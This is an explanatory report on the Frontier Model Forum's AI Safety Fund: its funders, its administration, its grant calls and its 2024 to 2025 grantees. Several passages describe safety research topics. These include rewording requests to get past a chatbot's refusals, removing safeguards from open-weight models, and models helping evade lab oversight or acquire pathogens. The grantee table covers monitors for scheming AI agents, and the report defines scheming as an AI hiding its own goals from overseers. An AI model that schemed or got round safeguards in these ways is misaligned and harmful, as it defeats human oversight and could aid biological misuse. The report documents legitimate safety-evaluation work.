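# The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum: its evaluation grants, 2023 to 2026

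## What is the AI Safety Fund, and who paid for it and ran it?

The AI Safety Fund is a pool of more than $10 million that pays outside researchers to test advanced AI models, above all for abilities that could help someone do serious harm. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it with four philanthropic donors on 25 October 2023. The four companies had set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, that July. A non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran the Fund at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the Fund itself since then.

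The Fund has made two rounds of grants. The first, in 2024, went to researchers the Fund had approached. For the second, Meridian published open calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents in November and December 2024. A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported that 11 grantees, selected from more than 100 proposals, had received more than $5 million. They include universities (Caltech, Toronto), non-profit research groups (SecureBio, FAR.AI) and companies (Faculty AI). The Forum reserves the remaining money for narrowly scoped projects on "urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security research, according to its *AI Safety Fund* page.

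### The terms

The Fund exists to study frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, on either ordinary performance tests or assessments of high-risk capabilities. This is wider than the everyday meaning, which is the best models of the moment. For example, a model released in May that loses to a rival released in March is still a frontier model if it beats everything that was already in wide use the previous May. Several companies can therefore have a frontier model at the same time. The Forum chose a wide definition to include more of the organisations that could contribute to its work.

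An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluation might test whether a model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a piece of software. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 200 questions about laboratory protocols with an answer key. Anyone can test two models on it and compare the scores.

The companies published a shared definition of red-teaming on the day they announced the Fund. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) defines it as a structured process of probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. For example, a red-teamer might reword a forbidden request forty times to find a version that the chatbot doesn't refuse. Finding one proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find one proves little, since another wording might have worked.

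An uplift study tests how much an AI model adds to what people can do by comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it. A model can score well on a benchmark and still add nothing to what a person could do with a search engine. In an uplift study, two groups of students might attempt the same computer break-in exercise, one with a chatbot and one with only a web browser. Meridian issued the calls under the name Meridian Prime. Meridian Prime's *RFP* (2024) for cybersecurity research called for participants with representative backgrounds and skills, and for comparisons between AI help and other kinds of help, such as ordinary software tools, internet access or expert coaching.

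An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, unlike a plain chatbot, which only answers. An agent told to fix a bug might open the files, edit the code, run the tests and try again when they fail. Meridian Prime's *RFP* (2024) on agents covered safety tests, as well as ways to verify an agent's identity and detect whether someone has tampered with it.

### The founding

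The Forum is a US non-profit under section 501(c)(6), a tax category for business leagues and trade associations rather than charities. Industry funds the Forum, which says it does not lobby. Earlier in 2023, its members had signed voluntary commitments on AI at the White House, including a pledge to make it easier for third parties to find and report vulnerabilities in the companies' systems.

The joint announcement of 25 October named Chris Meserole as the Forum's first executive director. He had directed the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The announcement also included the first money for the Fund, committed by the companies and their donors. The companies wrote that industry had advanced AI capabilities over the past year, and that the faster pace called for new academic research into safety. The Fund would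 support independent researchers anywhere in the world, whether they worked at universities, research institutes or startups.

The fund was meant mainly to support new model evaluations and red-teaming techniques that test for potentially dangerous capabilities. The companies expected this work to raise safety and security standards. They also hoped industry, governments and civil society would learn from it which controls they needed.

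The fund's narrow scope widened a little over time. In April 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* listed the priorities for future open calls as identifying safety-critical risks, assessing strategies against them and implementing mitigations. By November of that year, Meridian Prime's *RFP* (2024) for biosecurity research also invited work on fixing models as well as testing them, by removing hazardous knowledge from a model and by making models with public weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) harder to tamper with. The biosecurity and cybersecurity calls were still mostly for evaluation.

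The companies described the Fund as an important part of keeping their White House pledge. It could help only in part, because money helps outsiders find problems but does not give them a channel for reporting those problems to the company. The disclosure process that OpenAI and the others described in October 2023 was for AI labs to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The companies also did not promise grantees special access to their models. The April 2024 terms limited the money to research on deployed versions of frontier models, so a grantee would normally test a model already in use.

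### Who paid

The companies had four partners: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a Boston funder of AI and data projects; the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, a large Californian family foundation; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. From April 2024 the Forum listed Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that Schmidt co-founded, in his place.

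OpenAI explained in a footnote to its copy of the announcement that the Packard Foundation, one of the four supporters, intended to contribute but had not yet formally committed any funding. The footnote is missing from the Forum's own copy, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Packard appears on every later list of supporters, so it presumably did pay. But it is unclear whether the "over $10 million" announced on the first day included money that Packard had yet to commit.

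Neither the companies nor the Forum broke down the total in their announcements. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023), a list of grants from December 2023, includes $1,000,000 to the Meridian Institute in support of the AI Safety Fund. This is the only individual contribution on record, and it makes up a little under a tenth of the pool. The rest came from seven other sources in unknown proportions, so outsiders cannot work out whether the companies contributed most of the Fund or rather little. The published figures are compatible with describing it as either "industry-funded" or "philanthropic".

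The companies also wrote in October 2023 that they expected additional contributions from other partners. There is no sign that any arrived. The Forum described the Fund as a "$10 million+" initiative in April 2024, and it still gave that figure and the same eight funders after the second round of grants.

Amazon and Meta, which joined the Frontier Model Forum after its founding, are not among the named funders. In December 2025 the Forum credited its four founding companies by name, along with philanthropic partners "such as" the four donors. The newer members have probably not paid in, but the Forum has not said so, and "such as" means there may be a donor or two it did not name.

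The McGovern entry also shows that the foundation paid Meridian, not the Forum. The Forum's accounts are consistent with Meridian holding the Fund's money as well as running its programme. Siviq, a website that compiles data from non-profit tax filings, puts the Forum's revenue at about $2.0 million and its total assets at about $1.0 million in the filing it labels 2024, so those accounts cannot have held a pool of more than $10 million. These figures deserve some caution because they come from a third party's copy of a single filing.

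### Who decided what under Meridian

Under the original plan, the funders would supply the money and Meridian would administer it with support from an advisory committee. The committee would include independent outside experts, experts from AI companies and people with experience in grantmaking.

The Fund's administrator appears under two names, which refer to the same administrator for the Fund's purposes. The joint announcement named the Meridian Institute. A day later, the Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) named Meridian Prime. The April 2024 notice uses both names and applies the word "independent" or "independently" to each. Meridian's independence still allowed it to work with the industry. In its 2023 notice, Meridian promised to work in partnership with the Forum and draw on the technical and operational expertise of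 the Forum's member companies.

The Frontier Model Forum's and Meridian's notices about the Fund do not list the advisory committee's members. The founders did not give the committee's size, the balance between company and outside experts, or the length of a term. The only specific task on record is from April 2024, when the Forum said the committee would give guidance on additional opportunities to share the work that the Fund had paid for. It is unknown whether the committee also had a vote on grants or saw the proposals.

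This committee is easy to confuse with the Advisory Board mentioned in the early documents. In the joint announcement, the Forum planned to establish that board to guide its strategy and priorities. The Meridian Institute's notice repeats the plan but names the AI Safety Fund as the organisation that will establish the board. The wording is otherwise nearly identical, so this looks like a copying error. If it was deliberate, the Fund was to have a strategic board of its own, but there is no later trace of one.

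In the calls of late 2024, Meridian Prime said that "our grant evaluators" would judge each application on criteria including impact, feasibility, ethics and open access, but it did not name them. The biosecurity and cybersecurity calls also carry a leftover page header, dated May 2024, from a draft of the Fund's terms of reference for what appears to be a technical review (the last word is cut off). Meridian had apparently begun to write rules for technical reviewers soon after it launched the invited round, and then reused the file for the calls. Technical review was therefore probably separate from the advisory committee's work. The draft does not show who made the final choice once the reviewers had finished.

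Applicants could also agree to let Meridian pass their materials to other funders, and Meridian planned to share particularly strong proposals with philanthropists who were looking for projects in the area. A proposal that the Fund turned down could therefore, in principle, be funded elsewhere.

Applicants to the Fund had to be eligible under a conflict-of-interest policy and confirm in advance that they could sign the Fund's grant agreement. Meridian Prime linked to the policy and a template of the agreement in all three calls. Both files were on the Fund's website in November 2024, but no readable copy of either has turned up since.

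This gap matters because those files would contain the answers to several practical questions. The policy should state whether someone with shares in OpenAI or a consulting contract with Google could receive a grant. It might also state whether a company's expert on the committee had to step aside when a proposal concerned that company's model. The agreement should show who signed for the Fund (presumably Meridian, which held at least part of the money), who owned the results, and whether anyone had a right to see a paper before publication. Without the texts, none of these points can count for or against the Fund. Readers have only the assurance, which Meridian Prime printed in all three calls, that the Fund is independent of its funders and that critical views of them will not rule out a proposal.

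### The transfer of 2025

In early 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described Meridian Prime as the Fund's independent administrator. In June, Meridian announced that it would wind down its operations. The Forum then began managing the Fund directly and removed the sentence about independent administration from the page.

The change of administrator came in the middle of the second round. Proposals on biosecurity and cybersecurity had been due on 20 January 2025 and proposals on agents on 31 January, but the Frontier Model Forum did not announce the full list of 11 grantees until December. The Forum attributed the selection to "a rigorous review process" but did not say whose process it was. Meridian's evaluators had more than four months before the closure announcement, which is enough time to rank a hundred proposals, so the Forum may have inherited a finished list.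 It may also have made some or all of the choices itself. The applicants had answered calls from an administrator that described the Fund as independent of its funders, but by the time the grantees were announced, the Fund was run by the Forum, which those funders had founded.

The Forum has not published a list of the powers it took over. The table compares what the documents show about each task before and after the change. Tasks assigned to the Forum in the right-hand column are inferred from its statement that it manages the Fund directly and from the absence of any other administrator.

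| Task | Under Meridian | Under the Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Holding and paying out money | Meridian, which received the McGovern grant | The Forum |
| Setting topics and inviting proposals | Meridian published the calls; the funders had set the broad focus | The Forum, which plans narrowly scoped projects |
| Advice | Committee of outside experts, company experts and grantmakers, without published names | No mention of a committee |
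| Review of proposals | Unnamed evaluators | No published procedure for the remaining money |
| Conflicts of interest | A policy, linked from the calls | No mention of a policy |
| Agreements with grantees | A template, linked from the calls | The Forum, presumably including agreements already in force |
| Public announcements | Meridian and the Forum | The Forum |

The choice of topics for the remaining money probably matters most. The Forum now decides which urgent bottlenecks the narrowly scoped projects will address. This gives it more control over the agenda than an open call with published criteria would, because applicants to an open call can propose ideas the funder had not thought of. The Forum has removed from the Fund's page an invitation for researchers to fill in a form if they wanted to take part in future rounds. It has not announced another open call there, though it could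 still hold one.

The new task is also large for the Forum. The second round's grants alone come to about five times the Forum's total spending, which was roughly $1.0 million in the filing that Siviq labels 2024. The Forum may well have grown since.

Those who control the Fund and those who paid for it also overlap less than they did in 2023. The Forum, whose members are AI companies, has a single class of voting members, according to the same filing. If Amazon and Meta vote on the same terms as the founders, they have a say over the body that manages the Fund, although the Forum does not list them as having paid for it. Nothing the Forum has published about the transfer gives the four philanthropic donors, who did pay, a role in running what remains of the Fund.

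## How did the Fund choose projects in its two rounds?

The founders had planned to begin with an open competition. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that the Fund would issue its first call for proposals in the coming months and that it expected grants to follow shortly after. Instead, the Fund approached researchers for its first grants, and those without an invitation could not apply until November 2024. The Forum has not explained the change of plan.

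### The invited round of 2024

In April 2024, the Frontier Model Forum announced that the initial grants would go to "solicited grantees" researching new methods for evaluating the capabilities and risks of frontier models. It named evaluations, red-teaming and benchmarking as methods, and limited the grants to research on already deployed models.

An invitation probably did not guarantee a grant. In a progress update from the summer of 2024, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that the Fund had "recently solicited an initial round of proposals", so the invited researchers had to write proposals, and Meridian could presumably turn them down. The Forum did not say how many people the Fund had invited, who had suggested them or how many received money, so outsiders cannot work out an acceptance rate for this round. The rate would mean little anyway, since most of the selection took place before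 anyone wrote a proposal.

According to the April notice, the grantees' names would appear on the Fund's website in July. They seem to have appeared in November, in a post called "Update on the AISF grantmaking and upcoming funding opportunity". A link in the December 2025 grantee announcement suggests this, because the words "initial cohort" lead to that post in the copy held by Longterm Wiki, a website that collects material on AI risk. The Frontier Model Forum still lists the post by title among the Fund's news, but no readable copy has turned up, and the Forum did not repeat the list of grantees in its later announcements. The full set of names, projects and amounts is therefore missing.

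Two grantees, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, almost certainly got their money from the invited round. In its June 2025 update, *Latest from the FMF*, the Frontier Model Forum credited the Fund with supporting a biology benchmark from each. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, made one that tests whether a model can help with practical problems in virology experiments. Nemesys Insights, a small American company, made one about bacterial threats. The Forum did not say which round had funded them, but it said that both teams had finished earlier in 2025. Biosecurity proposals for the open round were not due until 20 January that year, so a team funded by that round would have had to apply, win a grant and complete a large benchmark in under five months.

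These two benchmarks are weak evidence of what the other invited researchers worked on, because the Forum mentioned them in an update about AI and biology, where it had no reason to mention a grant in another field, such as cybersecurity. The April notice did not single out biology.

The main advantage of an invited round is speed. The funder does not have to write a call, wait for it to circulate or read many proposals. In the open round, applicants had nine weeks to prepare biosecurity and cybersecurity proposals before the evaluators could start. A funder that already knows five suitable teams can write to all of them in an afternoon. Invitations also make sense when few people can do the work. A virology benchmark, for example, needs virologists to write and check the questions, and not many groups bring them together with people who test AI models.

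Other funders in the field have restricted applications for practical reasons. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page describes a programme with $12 million from the funder Open Philanthropy, which at the time considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. FAR.AI, which later won a grant from the Fund, said that it had limited capacity to evaluate applications and planned to publish open calls soon. Meridian may well have had similarly limited capacity in early 2024, when the Fund was a few months old.

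The drawback is that a funder can only invite people it or its advisers have heard of. A researcher at a small university with a good idea for a benchmark had no way to compete for the first grants. She could fill in the Fund's research interest form, but the Forum described it as a way to comment on the agenda or ask about taking part, not as an application. Outsiders also can't check the funder's choices as they could with an open call, by comparing the winners to the published topics and criteria. For the invited round there was only a general description of the research, which would fit almost any study of a deployed model's capabilities or risks.

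Who drew up the list matters more for the Fund than for most grantmakers because its advisory committee was to include experts from AI companies. The companies had some influence over who would test their models if those experts suggested names, but much less if Meridian's staff drew up the list alone. There is no evidence either way.

### The biosecurity call

Meridian opened the second round to academic labs, non-profits, independent researchers and "for-profit mission-driven entities". For biosecurity, Meridian Prime listed six topics as examples and said it welcomed other proposals in the field. Four topics were about measuring what models can do, and two were about changing models so they can do less.

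One topic was evading oversight. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might need outside help, for instance from a contract research organisation, which does laboratory work for clients, or a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments on instructions sent over the internet. Such businesses could notice a suspicious order. Meridian wanted tests of whether a language model could help hide the work's purpose, either by dealing with the business directly or by advising a person who did.

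Another was the use of language models with biological design tools. These are specialised AI programs that can, for example, propose new proteins, and many are hard to use without training. A chatbot could make them easier to use by running them for the user or explaining each step. The risk then comes from the combination, so a test of the chatbot alone would miss it. Meridian asked for benchmarks and uplift studies that covered both together.

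Meridian also wanted to know how well models could help someone with harmful aims do research, for example by summarising research, generating ideas and troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Meridian acknowledged that the same skills speed up medical research. This overlap makes the results difficult to interpret, because a high score shows only that a model is a useful laboratory assistant. Concluding that the model poses a risk requires a further argument about what attackers lack and what else they could consult.

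The last measurement topic was pathogen acquisition. Laboratories and governments control access to the most dangerous viruses, and Meridian asked for benchmarks and uplift studies to test whether models can provide enough information to help someone get around those controls.

The two remaining topics were about mitigation. The first was unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge, in this case knowledge that would help with biological misuse. Meridian noted that existing methods are typically fragile. A user can often recover the knowledge by wording a request cleverly or by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on new examples). Meridian wanted methods that hold up against both. The second topic was safeguards that are hard to remove from open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or block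 a user, but once the weights are public, anyone with the right skills can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

Meridian listed reading for applicants under every topic except pathogen acquisition. The lists include work by two of the Fund's corporate donors, Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as by RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Judging by its title, one of the think tank's articles recommends "risk assessments over evaluations" for AI-enabled biological tools. Meridian was asking for evaluations in that area, so it was willing to show applicants an opposing view.

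### The cybersecurity call

The cybersecurity call had four topics and no reading lists. One topic was realistic evaluations of offence, for which Meridian Prime wanted tests of whether frontier models can find and exploit new vulnerabilities, automate complex chains of attack and adapt existing attack code. The emphasis on realism is sensible because a model might solve isolated puzzles and still fail on a company network, where an intruder has to move between machines without losing track of the goal.

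Meridian made uplift studies a separate topic. It noted that language models could increase the number of competent defenders as well as attackers, so a study could be about either. Its requirement for several comparison groups addresses a common weakness in such experiments. If researchers compare people who have a chatbot only with people who have nothing, almost any help will look like uplift. Meridian also asked researchers to identify which variables affect success, so that a study could show, for example, whether a chatbot helps beginners more than professionals.

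Meridian's "interdisciplinary testing" topic covered attacks on people rather than software, such as phishing messages that trick an employee into giving away a password. Meridian wanted researchers to design evaluations with experts in psychology and behavioural science, and to cover images and video as well as text. The evaluations were to test whether models can defend against such attacks as well as carry them out.

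Forecasting differed from the other topics because its results could take years to check, and a grant lasted a year at most. Meridian was concerned that AI could make attacks cheaper and so increase both the number of attempts and the number of successes, and it asked for methods of predicting this accurately. A team can repeat another team's evaluation of an existing model a week later, but to check a forecast of how AI will affect cybercrime, it has to wait for those effects to appear.

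### The call on AI agents

Meridian Prime published the third call, "AI Agent Verification and Evaluation", a month later. It covered five topics, and much of it was about building things rather than testing them.

On the topic of agent identity, Meridian asked for cryptographic protocols that would give agents lasting identities, and for ways to detect tampering with the identity system. A firm's purchasing agent, for example, needs to check whether another agent that claims to represent a supplier really does, just as a web browser checks that a site really belongs to a bank. Meridian also wanted ways to spot unusual behaviour, which could be a sign that an attacker has taken over an agent whose identity is genuine.

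Oversight in deployment covered the use of agents within organisations. Meridian wanted systems that track where an agent came from and who has modified it, and methods for verifying that an agent's actions are legitimate. The aim was to help people notice problems and decide which to deal with first.

Meridian asked for ways to detect and analyse emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that appears unexpectedly as agents become more complex. It also asked for tests of whether an agent behaves consistently over time and how it responds to unfamiliar situations.

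Scalable oversight is supervision that still works when AI systems do more than people can check by hand. One approach is to have AI systems do part of the supervising, and another is to give human supervisors better tools. Meridian invited work on both, and on detecting when an agent goes outside safe limits.

The last topic, synthetic media, was about proving where digital content comes from and had little to do with agents. One technique hides a watermark in an AI-generated image, and another uses signed metadata to record how someone made a video. Meridian wanted benchmarks that test how well such techniques survive deliberate attempts to remove or forge them.

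### Money, time and criteria

The three calls had similar terms, with lower budgets for agents.

| Call | Opened | Proposals due | Budget per project | Projects planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 18 November 2024 | 20 January 2025 | $350,000 to $600,000 | 8 to 10, shared with cybersecurity |
| Cybersecurity | 18 November 2024 | 20 January 2025 | $350,000 to $600,000 | 8 to 10, shared with biosecurity |
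| AI agents | 16 December 2024 | 31 January 2025 | Up to $500,000 | Not stated |

No project could last longer than a year. Eight projects at the bottom of the grant range for biosecurity and cybersecurity would have cost $2.8 million, and ten at the top $6 million. Meridian was therefore prepared to commit between a quarter and more than half of the Fund's original pool to those two calls, before paying for any work on agents. It also said it might fund more projects if the proposals were good enough.

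A small team can write a benchmark within these limits, but an uplift study of the kind Meridian described is harder to fit in. Suppose a team recruits 120 people and divides them equally into four groups, one working with an AI model, one with ordinary software tools, one with a web browser and one with an expert coach. The maximum grant of $600,000 would give the team $5,000 per participant to cover everything, including its own salaries. Within a year, the team would also have to recruit people with representative skills, probably get approval from an ethics board, and complete the study.

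Meridian accepted questions about the first two calls for only one week, until 25 November, and planned to post its answers on 9 December. The University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC) circulated the calls to its researchers on 4 December, after the question period had closed. They still had almost seven weeks to prepare a proposal, but also had to meet the university's internal deadlines. For the agent call, Meridian referred applicants to its earlier answers and a question form, and warned that the holidays would delay its replies.

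The rule about deployed models became looser in the biosecurity call. For cybersecurity and agents, Meridian required projects to focus on "frontier AI models and their deployed versions". For biosecurity, it also accepted projects on applications of frontier models and on "relevant tools", such as biological design tools. This allowed research on specialised programs that do not meet the Forum's definition of a frontier model.

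Meridian used the same eight criteria in all three calls: impact, feasibility, relevance, peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity and accessibility. Impact meant the potential to improve safety in practice, including whether anyone could implement the results. For feasibility, applicants needed a timeline with milestones and a plan for likely problems. Relevance required a direct connection to frontier models and a discussion of earlier research.

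The peer review criterion required applicants to explain how they would get feedback from other researchers during the project, how they would use it and how the wider scientific community would validate the findings. This kind of review takes time, but it is valuable for benchmarks because mistakes in an answer key can make a good model score poorly.

To assess technical qualifications, evaluators considered applicants' degrees, publications and previous projects. Meridian was open to people without a track record if their project was particularly well scoped and promising, and suggested that they name experienced advisers. This gave newcomers a chance they had not had in the invited round, though established groups could still make their case more easily.

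The ethics criterion covered the risks of the research itself. Applicants had to say how they would store and protect sensitive data and what they would do if they unexpectedly discovered something dangerous. They also could not mislead collaborators without their informed consent. In the biosecurity call, Meridian gave contract research organisations and cloud laboratories as examples of such collaborators. This rule makes it harder to study the evasion of oversight. In the most realistic experiment, a model would place a disguised order for something harmless to see whether the laboratory notices. A laboratory that has agreed in advance may check the order more carefully than usual, and the experiment would then underestimate the risk. Meridian was probably right to require consent anyway, since covert orders could damage the trust of businesses that help to prevent misuse.

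For accessibility, Meridian preferred results under open-source licences but allowed applicants to justify restrictions where open access could cause harm. Biosecurity benchmarks often need this exception because their questions or answers can be information hazards, meaning true information that would help an attacker. In June 2025, for example, the Frontier Model Forum said that the release of Nemesys Insights' bacterial benchmark was waiting for an information hazard review.

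Finally, the equity criterion covered how the project would advance equity and diversity in the research community. Meridian did not publish weights for any of the eight criteria, so applicants could not tell whether a strong plan for open access would make up for a thin publication record, and readers of the final list cannot tell which considerations decided the selection.

### The 11 winners

The Frontier Model Forum announced the winners of the open round and their project titles, but not how much each received or which call each had answered. The last two columns of the table are inferred from the titles alone.

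| Grantee | Project title | Likely call | Closest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Building black box scheming monitors for Frontier AI agents | Agents | Scalable oversight |
| California Institute of Technology | AI-driven Detection of Protein Mimetic Biothreats with BioSentinel | Biosecurity | None listed; perhaps design tools |
| Institute for Decentralized AI (part of Cosmos Institute) | Scalable, Decentralized Oversight for Multi-Agent Networks | Agents | Scalable oversight |
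| Faculty AI | Automated Red-Teaming for Biosecurity Risks | Biosecurity | Several possible |
| FAR.AI | Quantifying the Safety-Adversary Gap in Large Language Models | Unclear | Unclear; perhaps tamper resistance |
| FutureHouse | Pioneering AI-Driven Experimental Design: Benchmarks for Responsible Innovation | Biosecurity | Research assistance |
| Morgan State University | Evaluating AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Operations (a comparison of how people perform when they have AI tools and when they don't) | Cybersecurity | Uplift studies |
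| Nemesys Insights | ICS Benchmark and Human Uplift Study | Cybersecurity | Realistic offence and uplift studies |
| SecureBio | Evaluations to Assess Agent AIs' Execution of Tasks That Could Enable Large-scale Harm | Biosecurity or agents | Several possible |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity Risk Evaluations of AI Agents with Computer Interaction Capabilities | Cybersecurity | Realistic offence |
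| University of Toronto | Analyzing the Emergent Role of Sanctioning in Regulating Multi-Agent LLM Systems | Agents | Emergent behaviour |

In the project titles, "scheming" means that an AI system pursues a goal of its own while hiding this from the people in charge of it. A black box monitor looks for signs of scheming in what the system writes and does, without access to its internal workings. ICS presumably stands for industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations and factories. Sanctioning means punishing those who break a rule, so the Toronto project appears to be about whether groups of AI agents discourage bad behaviour among themselves by punishing it.

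Two projects are hard to place. SecureBio specialises in biosecurity, but its project's title is about agents and does not mention biology. FAR.AI's title does not name a field. It could refer to the gap between a model's behaviour with ordinary users and its behaviour under attack, which would be relevant to any of the three calls.

Apart from those two, the awards divide evenly, with three each for biosecurity, cybersecurity and agents. Meridian had planned to fund eight to ten projects in biosecurity and cybersecurity together. Six projects in the table clearly belong to those areas, so the Fund reached eight only if both uncertain projects count. Either way, it did not use its option to fund more than ten.

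Four of the winners are universities, and the rest are non-profits, companies and institutes. The calls were also open to independent researchers, and one could have worked on a funded project, but the Forum named only organisations as grantees. This is not surprising, because two of the calls set a minimum budget of $350,000, which is a lot for one person to spend in a year.

### How competitive the open round was

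The Forum said that the 11 projects came from "over 100 competitive proposals", which puts the acceptance rate below 11 per cent. "Competitive" may describe every proposal submitted or only the stronger ones. If the Forum counted only the stronger ones, the acceptance rate among all proposals was even lower.

Leaving out desk rejections, which are applications that a funder turns down without a full review, can raise the acceptance rate substantially. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported both rates for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker associated with the effective altruism movement, for the 11 months to March 2024. That fund accepted 159 of 825 applications, or 19.3 per cent. Without desk rejections, the rate was 23.7 per cent.

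By either measure, the AI Safety Fund was about twice as selective as the Long-Term Future Fund. It was less selective than the Systemic AI Safety Grants, a British government programme with smaller grants, where the UK's AI Security Institute chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications, a rate below 7 per cent. The Institute named the two public funding bodies that led the evaluation, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, whereas the Forum said only that its own review was rigorous. A low acceptance rate cannot confirm that, because it depends as much on how widely a call circulates as on how carefully reviewers read the proposals.

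The Forum put the total for the 11 grants at more than $5 million, an average of more than about $454,000. If every project stayed within the highest budget limit, the average was at most $600,000. Individual grants may have varied a good deal, especially since the agent call had no minimum.

When the Forum announced the winners of this round, it also described its plans for the "remaining funds". The Fund had therefore rejected around 90 proposals or more while it still had money to give. The Forum gave no reason. The evaluators may have found few others worth funding, or the Fund may have wanted to keep a reserve for projects of its own design. The Forum also did not say how many proposals each call received. If 70 of them were about agents, for example, biosecurity applicants faced much less competition.

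### Topics without a winner

Several topics that Meridian requested appear in none of the winning titles. In cybersecurity, these are forecasting and attacks on people, such as phishing. In biosecurity, they are the evasion of oversight, pathogen acquisition and unlearning. In the agent call, they are cryptographic identity, tracking the origin of agents and synthetic media. The absence of synthetic media is the most surprising, because the Forum described the third call as being about "AI Agent Evaluation and Synthetic Content" when it announced the winners.

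A project's title is only a rough guide to its contents. Faculty AI's automated red-teaming could include questions about evading oversight or getting access to pathogens, and a project on dangerous tasks for agents could include phishing. A project on forecasting or watermarking, though, would probably have the topic in its title. Meridian had also called its topics examples, so the Fund had not promised to cover them all.

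The selection favoured measurement over mitigation. Eight of the 11 titles are about evaluating, quantifying or analysing what AI systems do. The other three, from Apollo Research, Caltech and the Institute for Decentralized AI, are about building something to detect or oversee threats. No title is clearly about making a model itself safer, although two of Meridian's six biosecurity topics were about that, and FAR.AI's project might touch on it. The Fund stayed close to its original purpose of paying for tests of dangerous capabilities.

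The Fund also seems to have returned to groups it knew. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, which had almost certainly received money in the invited round, both won grants in the open one. They had completed their first benchmarks in early 2025, around the time the evaluators would have been reading the new proposals. A team that has just delivered what it promised is a safe choice, and the criteria gave credit for previous projects. But an invitation in 2024 may also have helped these two groups win in the open round a year later. Without the full list of grantees from the invited round, it is impossible to say whether others applied again and lost, or whether more of the 11 winners had received money before.

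## How much was paid out, how quickly, and how does that compare with other funds?

The AI Safety Fund awarded a little over $9.2 million in its first 25 months. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), 12 recipients shared $4 million in the invited round, and 11 shared more than $5.2 million in the open round. The first grants were under way about six months after the fund's launch, but the competitive grants in the open round came two years after the launch.

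### The timeline

| Date | Event | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2023 | The companies announce the Fund; Meridian promises a call for proposals "within the next few months" | 0 |
| April 2024 | The Forum says that the first grants are going to invited researchers and promises their names for July | 159 to 188 |
| November 2024 | The Fund posts an update that appears to name the first grantees | 373 to 402 |
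| 18 November 2024 | Meridian opens the biosecurity and cybersecurity calls | 390 |
| 16 December 2024 | Meridian opens the call on AI agents | 418 |
| 20 January 2025 | Deadline for biosecurity and cybersecurity | 453 |
| 31 January 2025 | Deadline for AI agents | 464 |
| 12 May 2025 | Meridian announces that it is closing | 565 |
| 13 June 2025 | The Forum reports that two first-round benchmarks are finished | 597 |
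| November 2025 | The Forum awards the second round | 738 to 767 |
| 11 December 2025 | The Forum names the 11 winners | 778 |

Meridian had said "next few months", but it took more than a year. Applicants then waited 325 days after the first deadline, or 314 after the second, for the Forum to publish the list of winners. The names from the invited round were also about four months late.

The Forum says Meridian announced its closure in June 2025, but the Meridian Institute (2025) published its notice on 12 May. The Forum may have given the month in which it took over instead. Counting to 12 May, Meridian's evaluators had the biosecurity and cybersecurity proposals for 112 days before the closure became public, and the proposals on agents for 101 days.

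### Award, payment and announcement

The Forum made the second-round awards up to six weeks before it announced them. Applicants still waited nine to ten months from the January deadlines to the awards (274 to 314 days, depending on the call and the day in November when the award was made).

The date the money reached the grantees is less clear. In its December announcement, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that they "have received" more than $5 million, which suggests that it had paid them by then. But funders also use "received" when a grant agreement has been signed and the money will follow in instalments. A grantee's own start date would resolve this, but none has been found for the second round.

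A fund can pay out less than it approves. Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund recommended grants worth $6.29 million in the 11 months to March 2024 and paid out $5.36 million, about 15 per cent less. The Forum has published only one total for each round, not separate amounts for grants approved and paid.

There are no payment dates for the first round. According to the copy of the Frontier Model Forum's tax return on Siviq, the Forum paid no grants in the year to June 2024, so any first-round money paid by then must have come from Meridian. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights had enough support to finish their benchmarks before the Forum's June 2025 update, at most about 14 months after the first grants began.

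Meridian had limited second-round projects to one year. A team that started when the Forum made the awards in November 2025 and used the full year would finish in November 2026, so the lack of a paper in autumn 2026 is weak evidence that a project failed.

### Why it took so long

Neither Meridian nor the Forum has explained the delays. The documents record some plausible causes, but not how much delay each one added.

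The founders had already chosen Meridian as administrator when they announced the Fund, but little else was in place. According to the tax return, the Forum hired no employee besides its executive director until March 2024. Meridian also had to prepare legal texts. It seems to have finished the grant agreement that Meridian Prime linked to in its calls around the time the calls opened, since the file has "Round2" in its name and was in a web folder for November 2024.

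All this could account for a slow start, but it does not explain the seven months between the invited grants and the open calls. By April 2024, Meridian was already able to choose researchers and award them money.

Expert review also takes time, especially for proposals about biological weapons, which few people are qualified to judge. But the Fund had just over 100 proposals to read, and a British programme with three times as many applications planned to make its decisions within 66 days of its deadline. The Fund's review could have taken longer than that, but it is unlikely to have taken ten months.

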